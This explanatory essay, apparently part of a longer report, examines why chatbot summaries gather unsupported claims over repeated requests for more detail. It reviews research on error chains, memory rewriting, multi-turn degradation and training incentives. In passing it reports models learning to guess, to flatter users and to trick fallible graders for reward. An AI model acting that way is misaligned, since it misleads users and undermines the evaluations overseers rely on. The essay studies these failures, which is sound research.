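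An experiment could settle much of this by planting errors in the second version of a summary and then asking for more detail. Some errors would contradict the source and others would add claims that are not in it, and their number would vary from one to ten. If the planted errors led to more new unsupported claims when the user asked the model to expand its summary, but not when the user sent it back to the source, the main cause would be how the model interprets the request.

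### When each output is the next input

A model that works only from its last summary is like a player in a game of telephone, who passes on what the previous player said. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) simulated this game with English texts of 100 to 200 words. In each round, a model translated the text into another language and back into English, and the result became the input for the next round. After up to 100 rounds, a judge model checked the claims against the original.

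Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated a news item into Thai and back. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000 because a large rock had come loose from it. By the fiftieth, the fine had become compensation and there had been an explosion. In the last version, a small car received the compensation after a rock hit it. Each round made small changes to the previous version, and no later round restored the lorry because the model never saw the original again.

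The amount of factual loss depended on the languages used. When Llama translated news articles, the study's measure of this loss was more than four times as high through Thai as through French. The most demanding chains used two models and passed through four other languages in each round. In those chains, only 5% of the claims matched the original after ten rounds, and 4% after 100.

Rephrasing in English is closer to summarising. Mohamed and colleagues had models repeatedly rephrase 30 news articles, with instructions to keep the full meaning. Accuracy still fell steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds.

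These chains show that errors persist when nothing corrects them, but not that errors cause more errors. If each round spoiled a random 2% of what was still correct, only 13% would survive 100 rounds, even if existing errors had no effect on new ones. When the temperature setting, which controls how often a model picks a less likely word, was close to zero, translation through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. If errors reliably caused further errors, the text should have continued to get worse. Much of the damage at higher temperatures seems to come from fresh random choices in each round.

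The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. A chatbot that still has the source can use it to correct itself, which these chains could not do, so the study applies better to cases where the source has dropped out of the context.

#### Where open-ended chains end up

Errors in a chain may also tend in the same direction. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) started with 20 human-written texts and passed each one through 50 steps. They used six models and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new text, or continue it. At every step, they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

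They wanted to know whether different starting texts ended up alike. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of the chain from the value at the start:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

Differences between the texts survive in full if the slope *s* is 1, and every chain ends at the same value if it is 0. Perez and colleagues call the value towards which the chains converge an attractor. Its position is *I* ÷ (1 − *s*), and its strength is 1 − |*s*|. Suppose that positivity runs from −1 to 1, that *I* is 0.4 and that *s* is 0.2. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 ends at 0.3, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.5 stays there, so the gap between them shrinks from 1.0 to 0.2. The attractor is at 0.5 and has a strength of 0.8.

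Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. Another experiment, which varied only how much freedom the instruction gave, confirmed this pattern. The two freer tasks also produced more positive texts than rephrasing did. Some properties, such as a text's difficulty, could change little in a single step but greatly over many.

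This helps to explain how a summary can drift towards unrelated content. While the bus report still has unused facts, a request for more detail is a fairly constrained task, because the new sentences have to match something in the source. Once the summary contains nearly all of those facts, the same request is in effect an instruction to keep writing. Little then keeps the text specific to this council and this trial, and it may move towards whatever the model usually writes about city transport, including scooters. The rise in positivity also resembles the glowing last sentence that Yang and colleagues found in a summary about a tennis player.

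Perez and colleagues showed that tone, difficulty and length converge under open-ended instructions, but they did not measure topic. Extending their results to subject matter is a reasonable guess that researchers could test. If it is right, long summaries of different reports on the same broad subject should contain many of the same unsupported claims.

### How rewriting can lose a true fact

A chain of versions can drop correct claims as well as carry errors forward. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, studied assistants that keep a memory across many sessions with a user. In one design, the memory is a summary. After every session, the model rewrites it by combining the old summary with the new conversation, under a word limit that grows with the conversation history.

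They followed one fact in detail. In the fourth session, a user mentioned being loyal to a fictional skincare brand, VelvetEssence, and never brought it up again. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna maintained the memory and had instructions to preserve every product the user named.

| After session | Length of memory (words) | Where the brand appears | Answer when asked for the brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 340 | Word 136 (40% of the way through) | Correct |
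| 30 | 1,255 | Word 1,164 (93%) | Correct |
| 35 | 1,470 | Nowhere | "Not specified" |
| 45 | 1,776 | Nowhere | A different brand |
| 50 | 1,943 | Nowhere | No information |

The memory grew to almost six times its original length, but it lost the fact. As new material came in, the line about the brand moved towards the end of the text. Every rewrite between sessions 31 and 35 exceeded the word limit, and the program cut the excess from the end.

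A second memory, a notebook that GPT-4o mini maintained, lost the same fact after first recording it incorrectly. Its first note described the brand as the user's preferred "store". From session 12 on, when asked which cosmetics brand the user liked, the model named the neighbour's brand, because only that note contained the word "cosmetics", although the correct name was still in the notebook. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five, none of which contained the fact. By the end, the model was naming the brand that a roommate liked.

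These two cases were hand-picked, but the losses were widespread. By session 50, the rewritten summaries had lost 56% of the tested facts with GPT-6 Luna and 60% with Claude Haiku 5.5. The word limit caused some of this loss, since it held the summary to about 2% of the length of the history. A user who asks for more detail is usually lifting such a limit. With the notebook, the same models lost only 9% and 1%. Systems that stored the original conversations word for word lost nothing from storage, although they did not always find the right passage.

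In the bus example, each version keeps every claim from the one before. A real chatbot may rewrite the whole summary each time, so a correct figure in version two can be missing from version four even though the text is longer. The model can recover the figure in the next round if the report is still in the context, but it may not be able to after compaction.

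## The view that training rewards an answer over "there is nothing more"

None of the explanations so far accounts for why a chatbot keeps writing when it has little left to report. For the fourth bus summary, the model could have added the report's few unused facts and said there was nothing else, but the report didn't support most of what it added.

A request for "more detail" encourages the model to add something, because it implies that more detail exists. The model would have to contradict the user to say otherwise, and on this view its training makes that unlikely. Developers first train a model to predict text, then adjust it using grades given to its replies. If graders score a full answer higher than an honest "that is all the report contains", the model learns to give the full answer. This view is compatible with the idea that reliable material runs out, since training would explain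 why the model keeps adding detail after that point.

### The incentive to guess

*Why language models hallucinate*, a research paper OpenAI released in September 2025, makes the general argument. It reports that three popular chatbots were asked for the title of one author's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. The paper argues that such errors would arise in the first stage of training even if the training text contained no mistakes. Santosh Vempala, who worked on the paper with OpenAI researchers, said in a December 2025 talk that the later stage makes the problem worse because it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer.

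OpenAI illustrates the incentive with a model that is asked for someone's birthday but has no information about it. If it guesses 10 September, it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but if it answers "I don't know", it is certain to score zero. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses would get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, yet a test that counts only correct answers would rank it above a model that always answers "I don't know".

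Vempala's remedy is to give one point for a correct answer, zero for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If an error costs *c* points and the model's guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing pays only when:

*p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three, only if it is more than 75% sure.

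The same choice of scoring decides which bus summary is rated better. The third version has 26 supported claims and 4 unsupported ones, and the fourth has 38 and 22. If a grader counts only supported claims, the fourth version scores higher, 38 to 26. If the grader also subtracts a point for each unsupported claim, the third version scores higher, 22 to 16.

Figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) show how much a count of correct answers can leave out. The models answered short factual questions from the SimpleQA test without searching the web. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, with one point subtracted for each wrong answer.

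| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 15 |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 8 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats GPT-5 thinking mini by two points. It also gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

A guessed birthday on a quiz is occasionally right, but the council's report doesn't mention shopkeepers, so a perfect grader would never reward a summary's claim about them. Real graders make mistakes, though. In Ding and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 caught 71% of unfaithful sentences and the larger MiniCheck model caught 26%. If a grader as weak as MiniCheck gave one point for each claim it accepted and took one off for each it rejected, an unsupported claim would earn 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48 points on average. With GPT-5 as the grader, it would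 lose 0.42. The MiniCheck grader would have to deduct almost three points per rejected claim before unsupported claims stopped gaining points on average. OpenAI describes a similar problem in its own training, in which models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward.

### Learning from preferences

There is rarely a single right answer to a request for a summary, so developers often train on comparisons. A reviewer, who may be a person or a model, sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Direct preference optimisation, a common training method, then adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

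loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(*p*(chosen) ÷ *p*₀(chosen)) − ln(*p*(rejected) ÷ *p*₀(rejected))])

Here *p* is the probability that the model writes a given reply, and *p*₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model writes it. The function σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the chosen reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

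The formula doesn't include the reviewer's reason for preferring one reply, so if longer replies win more often, the model can learn to write longer ones. Someone comparing the fourth bus summary with a shorter one that stops after covering the available facts will quickly notice the extra detail but may miss the unsupported claims.

A model can learn the wrong feature from preference training even when the goal is faithfulness. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained small models on pairs of summaries in which the rejected one was a deliberately corrupted copy of the other. A model with half a billion parameters got its best faithfulness score, 0.77, when the corruption swapped some facts and lightly rewrote the text. With heavy rewriting, the score was 0.71, slightly worse than the 0.73 from training only on good summaries. Lakara and colleagues suggest that after uncontrolled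 rewriting, the model learns the style of the preferred summaries instead of their faithfulness. That may be part of the reason, but style can hardly explain why swapping facts without any rewriting also gave 0.71.

There is also evidence that pleasing users can conflict with accuracy. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for this tendency and used the scores in training. The average score on its test fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), reducing this tendency can somewhat reduce user satisfaction. Accepting a user's assumption that a document must contain more detail is a mild form of this agreeableness.

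Reviewers who can check the source judge summaries more strictly. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of human and model summaries, raters saw the source document next to the summaries. They rated the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as more coherent than the human ones, but less informative and less faithful. They ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. The models' summaries were also longer relative to the source than the human ones in all five collections. That fits with a learned preference for length, but it doesn't show where the preference came from, since the models may have been copying long summaries in their training text.

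### Summaries of topics that the documents never mention

In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of whether models will say that there is nothing to report. They gave five models sets of two to ten documents, either news articles or conversations, averaging about 750 words each. In 250 cases, they asked for a summary of the documents' content on a topic that fitted the general theme but did not appear in any of them. They told the models to reply "No insights found" if there was nothing relevant.

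GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised a topic absent from the source in up to 79.35% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in up to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B did best, giving the correct reply in 71.08% of the news cases, but it still summarised an absent topic in about 29% of them. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. They might have declined even less often in an ordinary chat, because a user who types "more detail" doesn't usually supply the words for declining.

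However, a tendency to please the user isn't the only possible cause. The models declined less often as the number of documents grew, especially with conversations. The instruction was the same for two documents as for ten, so the incentive to answer should have been the same. But with more documents, it was harder to be sure that a topic was absent, and there was more loosely related material that a model could mistake for it. Llama's rate of correct replies fell by less than 8 points, so some models handled the extra text much better than others.

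The same study suggests that models with little to say pad their summaries more often than they invent facts. Belem and colleagues examined more than 700 bullet points from two-document summaries, this time on topics that the documents did cover. They classed no more than 9% of any model's errors on the news articles as fabrications. Many more were generic statements that added nothing, or points that broke the instructions by repeating earlier ones or straying from the topic. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash also tended to end with one or two "takeaway" points, much like the glowing last line about the tennis player in Yang and colleagues' study. Padding is less harmful than an invented fact, but it shows that models keep writing after they run out of useful material.

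A stricter request produced a similar result. When Belem and colleagues asked only for points that several documents shared, there was less to report. The summaries did get shorter, but the share of points that failed the test rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. The models had evidently responded to the narrower request without narrowing their answers enough. (A point could fail this test while being faithful to one of the documents, so these aren't rates of invention.)

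### Questions about deleted images

OpenAI tested newer models by removing the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, so the right response was to point out that there was no chart. It reported in August 2025 that its o3 model gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning switched on.

Such a large improvement between two successive models suggests that training can both cause and correct the problem. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. For some of these tasks, OpenAI had removed important content, such as the image a question was about, so the deleted-image test closely resembled the model's training.

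The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader collection of questions that are unanswerable, badly posed or missing information. GPT-5 appropriately declined to answer 53% of them, up from 44% for o3. If GPT-5 had learned a general habit of declining, it should have improved more.

A request for more detail when the summary already covers nearly everything in the document may be more like those harder questions than the one about a missing chart. The bus report is in the context and the request looks reasonable, so nothing is obviously missing. The model would have to compare its summary with the report to detect that little is left to add. Claude models have also improved on prompts with missing attachments, but a missing attachment, like a missing chart, is easy to detect.

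The improvement matches what OpenAI says it wants from its models. OpenAI considers errors worse than abstentions and treats abstaining as part of humility, which it lists among its core values. It cites its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, in support. By that standard, a model asked for a fourth bus summary should at least tell the user when the report contains nothing more. The AbstentionBench result shows that a model's actual behaviour can be far from a stated rule.

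### Size, generation and reasoning

If faulty incentives cause much of the drift, models with better training should make fewer unsupported claims. The table gives error rates from the February 2026 *HALLUHARD* tests, averaged over the four subjects.

| Difference | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | GPT-5 nano: 85.1% | GPT-5: 71.8% |
| Larger model | Claude Haiku 4.5: 79.5% | Claude Opus 4.5: 60.0% |
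| Newer generation | GPT-5: 71.8% | GPT-5.2: 58.8% |
| Reasoning switched on | GPT-5.2: 58.8% | GPT-5.2 thinking: 53.8% |
| Reasoning switched on | DeepSeek Chat: 75.8% | DeepSeek Reasoner: 76.8% |
| Web search added | GPT-5.2 thinking: 53.8% | With search: 38.2% |
| Web search added | Claude Opus 4.5: 60.0% | With search: 30.2% |

Larger and newer models do better, as the view predicts. But they have also learned more facts, which reduces the need to guess, so the improvement could come from better incentives, better knowledge or both. The models tested have since been superseded, though the questions were hard enough to leave even the best of them plenty of room to improve.

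The effect of reasoning is less regular. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. With more reasoning, the number of different references to check also rose, from 647 to 920 for GPT-5.2 and from 734 to 1,073 for Opus. At the same error rate, a longer answer contains more errors, so extra reasoning can leave the reader worse off unless it also makes each claim more reliable.

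Web search gives a model real documents to work from, which makes that part of the test more like summarising. On the research questions, searching reduced the share of GPT-5.2 thinking's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%. But 51.6% of its claims still cited a source that didn't support what was attributed to it, down from 73.8% without search. Opus improved much more on this measure, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Part of the remaining error arose because the models could not open many papers that were available only as PDFs, a problem that doesn't affect a chatbot with the whole bus report in its context.

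In a smaller experiment in the same study, the researchers asked models 350 short questions, some about invented things and others about real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists. Models were more likely to decline questions about invented works and papers than about obscure real ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure subject leaves some traces in the training text, so a guess could be right and is worth making. GPT-5.2 also declined more often when it reasoned first, while DeepSeek's model declined less often.

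By this account, a model is likely to guess when it has nearly exhausted a document. The topic is familiar, the report has just supplied many true statements about it, and a claim about shopkeepers near the station is plausible for a council report. The models also declined far more often in short answers than in long, open-ended ones. In a long reply, a model can express uncertainty about one point and still write confidently about the rest.

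### The gap between human and model summaries

More recent models have not closed the gap with human summarisers. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 between March and May 2026. For the science news collection, they divided the source papers into three groups by length. The same five models then scored the summaries from 1 to 5, excluding each model's scores for its own summaries.

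| Length of paper | Human lead in faithfulness | Human lead in informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest third | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Middle third | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Longest third | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The human lead in faithfulness more than doubled from the shortest papers to the longest. This counts against the idea that a shortage of material causes most errors, because long papers offer more to report. But it doesn't favour the training view in particular, because both columns would also rise together, as they do, if the models neglected parts of a long source.

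The measure itself is also uncertain. In this collection, human summaries scored lower than the models' when checked against the source alone (0.689, against 0.724 to 0.752), so the judges were apparently giving people credit for outside background. In the other four collections, where the instructions forbade outside information, human summaries led by about 0.06 on the same source-only check. The models scored between 0.721 and 0.803 there, so a sizeable share of their claims still lacked support in the source. Each of these was a single summary of limited length, written before anyone had asked for more detail.

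### Training aimed at faithfulness

Two studies trained models to avoid unsupported content. Huang and colleagues collected almost 112,000 summaries of news articles and chats by four small models, and had GPT-4o mark the phrases that the source did not support. Smaller models produced unfaithful summaries more often. The one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 did so for 83% of the chats, compared with 30% for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

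One of their methods, called unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of each marked token. If the model gives such a token a probability *p*, the penalty is:

penalty = −ln(1 − *p*)

A token with a probability of 0.9 incurs a penalty of 2.30, and one with a probability of 0.1 incurs 0.11, so training concentrates on the mistakes the model is most likely to make. The method weights these penalties against ordinary training on faithful summaries.

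The improvements were consistent but small. For chats summarised by the larger Llama model, GPT-4o's faithfulness rating rose from 4.58 to 4.75, and AlignScore rose from 0.900 to 0.918. GPT-4o had also marked the training data, so the first gain may be partly due to the model learning what GPT-4o penalises. AlignScore is independent of GPT-4o but sensitive to wording. It fell by 14 points when Mujahid and colleagues paraphrased legal summaries, so a rise of less than two points could come from a change in style.

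Lakara and colleagues found that the benefit was smaller for larger models. Their table compares faithfulness scores for the original Qwen2.5 models, versions trained on good summaries alone, and versions trained on preferences.

| Parameters | Original | Good summaries only | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
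| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

At 7 billion parameters, training on preferences was no better than training on good summaries. The original model already scored 0.95, so neither method had much to correct on this task. Both studies used ordinary requests for a summary, which the source could satisfy, so a model could be trained on all of their examples without one in which the best reply was to stop.

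## Whether many requests do more harm than one long request

A user who wants a 60-claim summary of the bus report could ask for it all at once, or ask for a short summary and then type "more detail" three times. The four explanations lead to different predictions about whether the second method is worse. A test has to compare final summaries of equal length, because longer summaries tend to be less faithful however the user asks for them.

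The bus report would be a poor test because it contains only 40 facts. A 60-claim summary of it can be at most 67% faithful, and the four-round version already reached 63%, so one long request could do only slightly better. A fair comparison needs a source with many more facts than the final summary has claims.

No published study seems to have compared many requests with one long request, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from experiments that spread a task over several messages, which differs in important ways from asking for more detail.

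### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave models the same instructions either all at once or piece by piece. The 600 instructions covered six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, issuing commands to other software, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then says in separate messages how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

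For most tasks, a second model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

The paper's introduction gives average performance as 90% with full instructions and 65% when they arrive in pieces, but the averages across all models and tasks in its results table work out to about 66 and 39 out of 100. The other headline figure, an average relative loss of 39%, does match the table.

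In a control condition, models received all the pieces in one message as a bulleted list and scored 95% as well as they did with the original instruction. The rewording therefore lowered their scores only slightly, and most of the loss came from spreading the pieces over several turns.

Scores fell mainly because the models became less reliable. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only about 16%, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. The same conversation could go well once and badly the next time, so a user can't infer much about the average from one bad experience.

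#### The summary task

For the summary task, the model received 20 documents and a question, and had to write a bullet-point summary of at most 300 words, with citations. In the split version, the model received two documents in each of ten turns and updated its summary every time. Two of the 15 models could not fit the documents into their context.

| Model | Full instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces over ten turns |
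|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |
| o3 | 30.7 | 30.4 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |
| Command A | 24.3 | 21.3 | 4.9 |
| Average of 13 models | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

The average loss was about a third, on a score that measures whether a summary includes the right points and cites the right documents. A model can therefore lose marks by leaving things out, even if what it does write is faithful to the source. There is some evidence that models left things out. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% each for the second and third turns.

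The word limit also makes the result harder to interpret. Models often exceeded it over several turns, so Laban and colleagues shortened every bullet point by the same proportion, which may have removed facts that the model had reported correctly. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), a follow-up study, dropped the summary task, citing models' very low scores even with full instructions and too much variation in the scores to isolate the effect of the conversation.

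#### Longer answers and restated instructions

Answers also grew as the conversations went on. In the summary, Python and database tasks, the first attempt was about as long as a single-turn answer, but each later attempt was longer. Across these tasks and table captions, final answers were 20% to 300% longer than those written in one turn. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer, averaging 850 characters compared with 668. Laban and colleagues attribute the growth to models building on earlier attempts without removing assumptions that turned out to be wrong.

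They also tested whether repeating the instructions would help. The test used two models and the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, so it did not include summaries. One method restated all the instructions in an extra turn at the end, while the other repeated all the earlier instructions in every turn.

| Condition | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
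| Pieces over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Restated once at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Restated in every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss. Scores were still 14 to 18 points lower than with the single message containing all the pieces, even though the last message also contained the whole task. The main difference was the earlier conversation, including the model's own failed attempts. According to the version that Laban, Hayashi and colleagues published in 2026, the last message also told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, so even an explicit warning didn't eliminate their effect.

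### Newer models

The problem persists in newer models. When Laban's team repeated the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss was 33%, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same kind of test on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Luna lost the least, 13.7 points out of 100, and Qwen3-14B the most, 22.4. Summaries were the most stable of the six tasks, although scores as low as those in the original study may have had little room to fall.

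They then tested whether the models' own replies had caused the loss. They replayed each conversation with the same user messages but replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". Average performance rose from 55.0 to 57.7 points. To check whether the shorter context explained the gain, they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. In the 264 conversations where they compared the two methods, performance rose by 6.8 points with the longer replacements and 6.9 with the short ones.

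The content of earlier replies can help as well as harm. Removing the replies raised scores for software commands by 22 points but lowered them for Python by 13, presumably because a half-finished program is worth keeping. The effect on summaries was small. Among tasks graded right or wrong, removing the replies turned 51% of failed conversations into successes and 15% of successful ones into failures. Some of those new successes may be due to chance, since rerunning an unchanged conversation can also change the result.

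Results from real chats are similar. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often improved the next answer and made it about 25% shorter. With the full replies in context, models tended to rehash them. A judge model rated the answers' general quality but not their faithfulness to a document.

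*Found in Conversation* (2026) also gives the training view some support. It concludes that training a model on its own single-turn behaviour can largely close the gap caused by incomplete instructions. If so, much of the loss comes from how models have learned to behave in conversations, which developers can change.

### Whether these findings apply to "more detail"

The biggest cause of failure in these experiments is missing from the bus example. A model told only that Jay is preparing for a snowball fight has to guess the rest or respond with a clarifying question, and a later message may prove the guess wrong. A model summarising the bus report has all 40 facts from the start, and a request for "more detail" adds nothing that could contradict the first summary.

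A further test by Laban and colleagues suggests that the number of turns does little harm by itself. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translate ten-sentence German documents, two sentences per turn, and neither model did worse than when it received the whole document at once. They suggest that models do worse over many turns when each new piece of information changes the whole answer, but not when they can complete each part separately. By that reasoning, a model should be fairly unlikely to drift if it adds a paragraph of unused facts to its last summary, and more likely to drift if it rewrites the whole summary.

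The tendencies for answers to grow longer and for the model to rely on its earlier attempts are more likely to carry over, because neither depends on new information. The bus user is worse off in one respect, because later messages in the experiments eventually supplied the facts the model had guessed at. If a model misreads "more detail" as a request for background on free buses, asking for "more detail" again doesn't correct the mistake.

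A small demonstration in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) comes closer to answering this question, because the models had the whole document throughout. The document combined two research articles, and every model detected this when the questions were sent with it. When the questions were sent later, some leading models gave answers that the document didn't support. Because the demonstration used only one document, it points to a possible problem but doesn't reliably measure it.

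### Revising a long report

The closest larger study concerns research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five agents to revise their first reports. In one condition, they asked the agents only to reflect on the report and revise it, a request almost as vague as "more detail". In another, the feedback named something missing from the report.

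They measured citation faithfulness, the share of cited claims that the cited pages support. They also measured how much of the required content already in a report became less complete or disappeared. The table averages the results over three question sets for the four agents that give citations.

| Agent | Faithfulness, vague request | Faithfulness, named gap | Content damaged, vague request | Content damaged, named gap |
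|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | −6.6 points | −14.5 points | 14.9% | 29.7% |
| Sonar Deep Research | −61.3 points | −19.5 points | 20.5% | 34.3% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | −5.5 points | −6.9 points | 8.5% | 38.6% |
| DR Tulu | −4.1 points | −4.8 points | 11.4% | 23.5% |

Every agent became less faithful after a single revision, whichever request it received. This is the best evidence so far that a second round can do harm even when the model can return to its sources. Sonar's drop after the vague request is so much larger than the others that it may come from how that product handles citations in a second reply.

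When a request named the missing item, the agents added it more than 90% of the time, but they damaged more of the existing content than after a vague request, and three of the four also lost more faithfulness. This suggests that naming a subject doesn't ensure the rest of the text is left alone. It doesn't show that specific requests are always worse, because these agents search for new material and may rebuild the report around it.

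The study has no comparison group with a single request for the revised report's length and content, so it can't separate the harm of a second request from the difficulty of writing a fuller report.

Other studies show that the effect of another round depends on what it asks for. In *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025), each round consisted of finding and correcting errors, and most of the low-scoring summaries improved. But *Controlled Attribute-Specific Summarization of Interrogative Dialogues* (2026) reports that summaries of witness interviews got worse from the second round of refinement. Damage can also build up over many edits. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) found that leading models had degraded 25% of a document's content after 20 interactions.

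Asking for detail can improve accuracy. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) gave models hard maths problems and up to 11 follow-up requests, showing them only their own last answer each time. By the last turn, Llama 3.1 8B had about 82% of the answers right when asked to elaborate on each step, compared with 34% when asked just to improve the solution. Spelling out a calculation can expose a mistake in it, but expanding a summary's sentence about shopkeepers can't make it faithful to a council report that doesn't mention them.

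On this evidence, four rounds of requests are probably somewhat worse than one request for a summary of the same length, mainly when the model rewrites its last version. Yang and colleagues found that summaries written in one go also tend to be least faithful at the end, so much of the drift that users notice would still come from the extra length.

### What each explanation predicts

Four comparisons would help distinguish between the explanations. Each prediction below assumes that only one explanation is correct and that the final summaries are equally long.

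| Comparison | Material runs out | Attention shifts | Errors carry forward | Training rewards an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four requests instead of one | No difference | Slightly worse | Worse if early versions contain errors | No difference at a fixed length |
| Source pasted again before the last request | No difference | Better | Little difference, as the errors remain | No difference |
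| Error planted in the earlier summary | No extra new errors | No extra new errors | More new errors | No extra new errors |
| Named subject instead of an open request | Better if it has unused facts | Slightly better, as it points to a passage | Better if the model returns to the source | Better, unless the source doesn't cover it |

The attention view predicts only a small difference between one request and four. If attention were spread evenly, the bus report would get 87% of it at the end of a 60-claim summary written in one go, compared with 77% for the fourth version. Pasting the report in again before the last request would bring its share back to 87%.

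Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *KnowMT-Bench*, provide indirect evidence on the second comparison. They asked models the same question in medicine, finance or law, either alone or after the models had answered one to four related questions. Answers were less accurate after the earlier questions, but supplying retrieved documents could reverse the decline. Those models had been working from memory, so the finding shows that having a source helps, but not whether supplying it a second time would.

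Naming a subject is the weakest of the four tests because an improvement would be consistent with every explanation. The test would be more useful with subjects that the source never mentions. If the training view is right, the model will write about them anyway.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could start with 60 recent reports that are unlikely to be in any model's training data, and have people list the facts in each. They would ask for final summaries of two lengths. The shorter would have about half as many claims as the report has facts, so the model couldn't run out of material, and the longer would have about one and a half times as many claims as the report has facts.

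In the single-request groups, the model would receive the report once or twice, with either an open request for a long summary or one that asks for particular detail on two named sections. That makes four groups. The four-round groups would vary the same two things, with the second copy of the report arriving just before the last request. They would also use three kinds of history:

- the model's earlier summaries exactly as it wrote them;
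- the same summaries with every unsupported claim replaced by a supported one;
- the corrected summaries with a fifth of their claims replaced by errors, half of them contradictions and half additions.

The second and third histories would be the same length, so any difference between them would come from the errors. The experiment would have 16 groups, 12 of them with four rounds. Because conversations vary so much from run to run, each model should repeat every condition five times, for a total of 9,600 final summaries per model (60 × 16 × 2 × 5).

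Every final request would state the same target length. Since models often miss such targets, the researchers would compare only summaries whose claim counts were within 10% of each other, and report how many summaries they excluded. Shortening the longer summaries instead would risk the problem Laban and colleagues had with their bullet points.

To compare one request with four, the researchers would score the whole final summary. Within the four-round groups, they would score only the newly added claims and count repeats of the planted errors separately. They would also record coverage. Readers who didn't know which group a summary came from would check a sample of the judge model's verdicts.

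If summaries at the shorter length were already much less faithful after four rounds than after one, a shortage of material could not explain the drop. The evidence against that explanation would be even stronger if the longer summaries were at least as faithful as the shorter ones.

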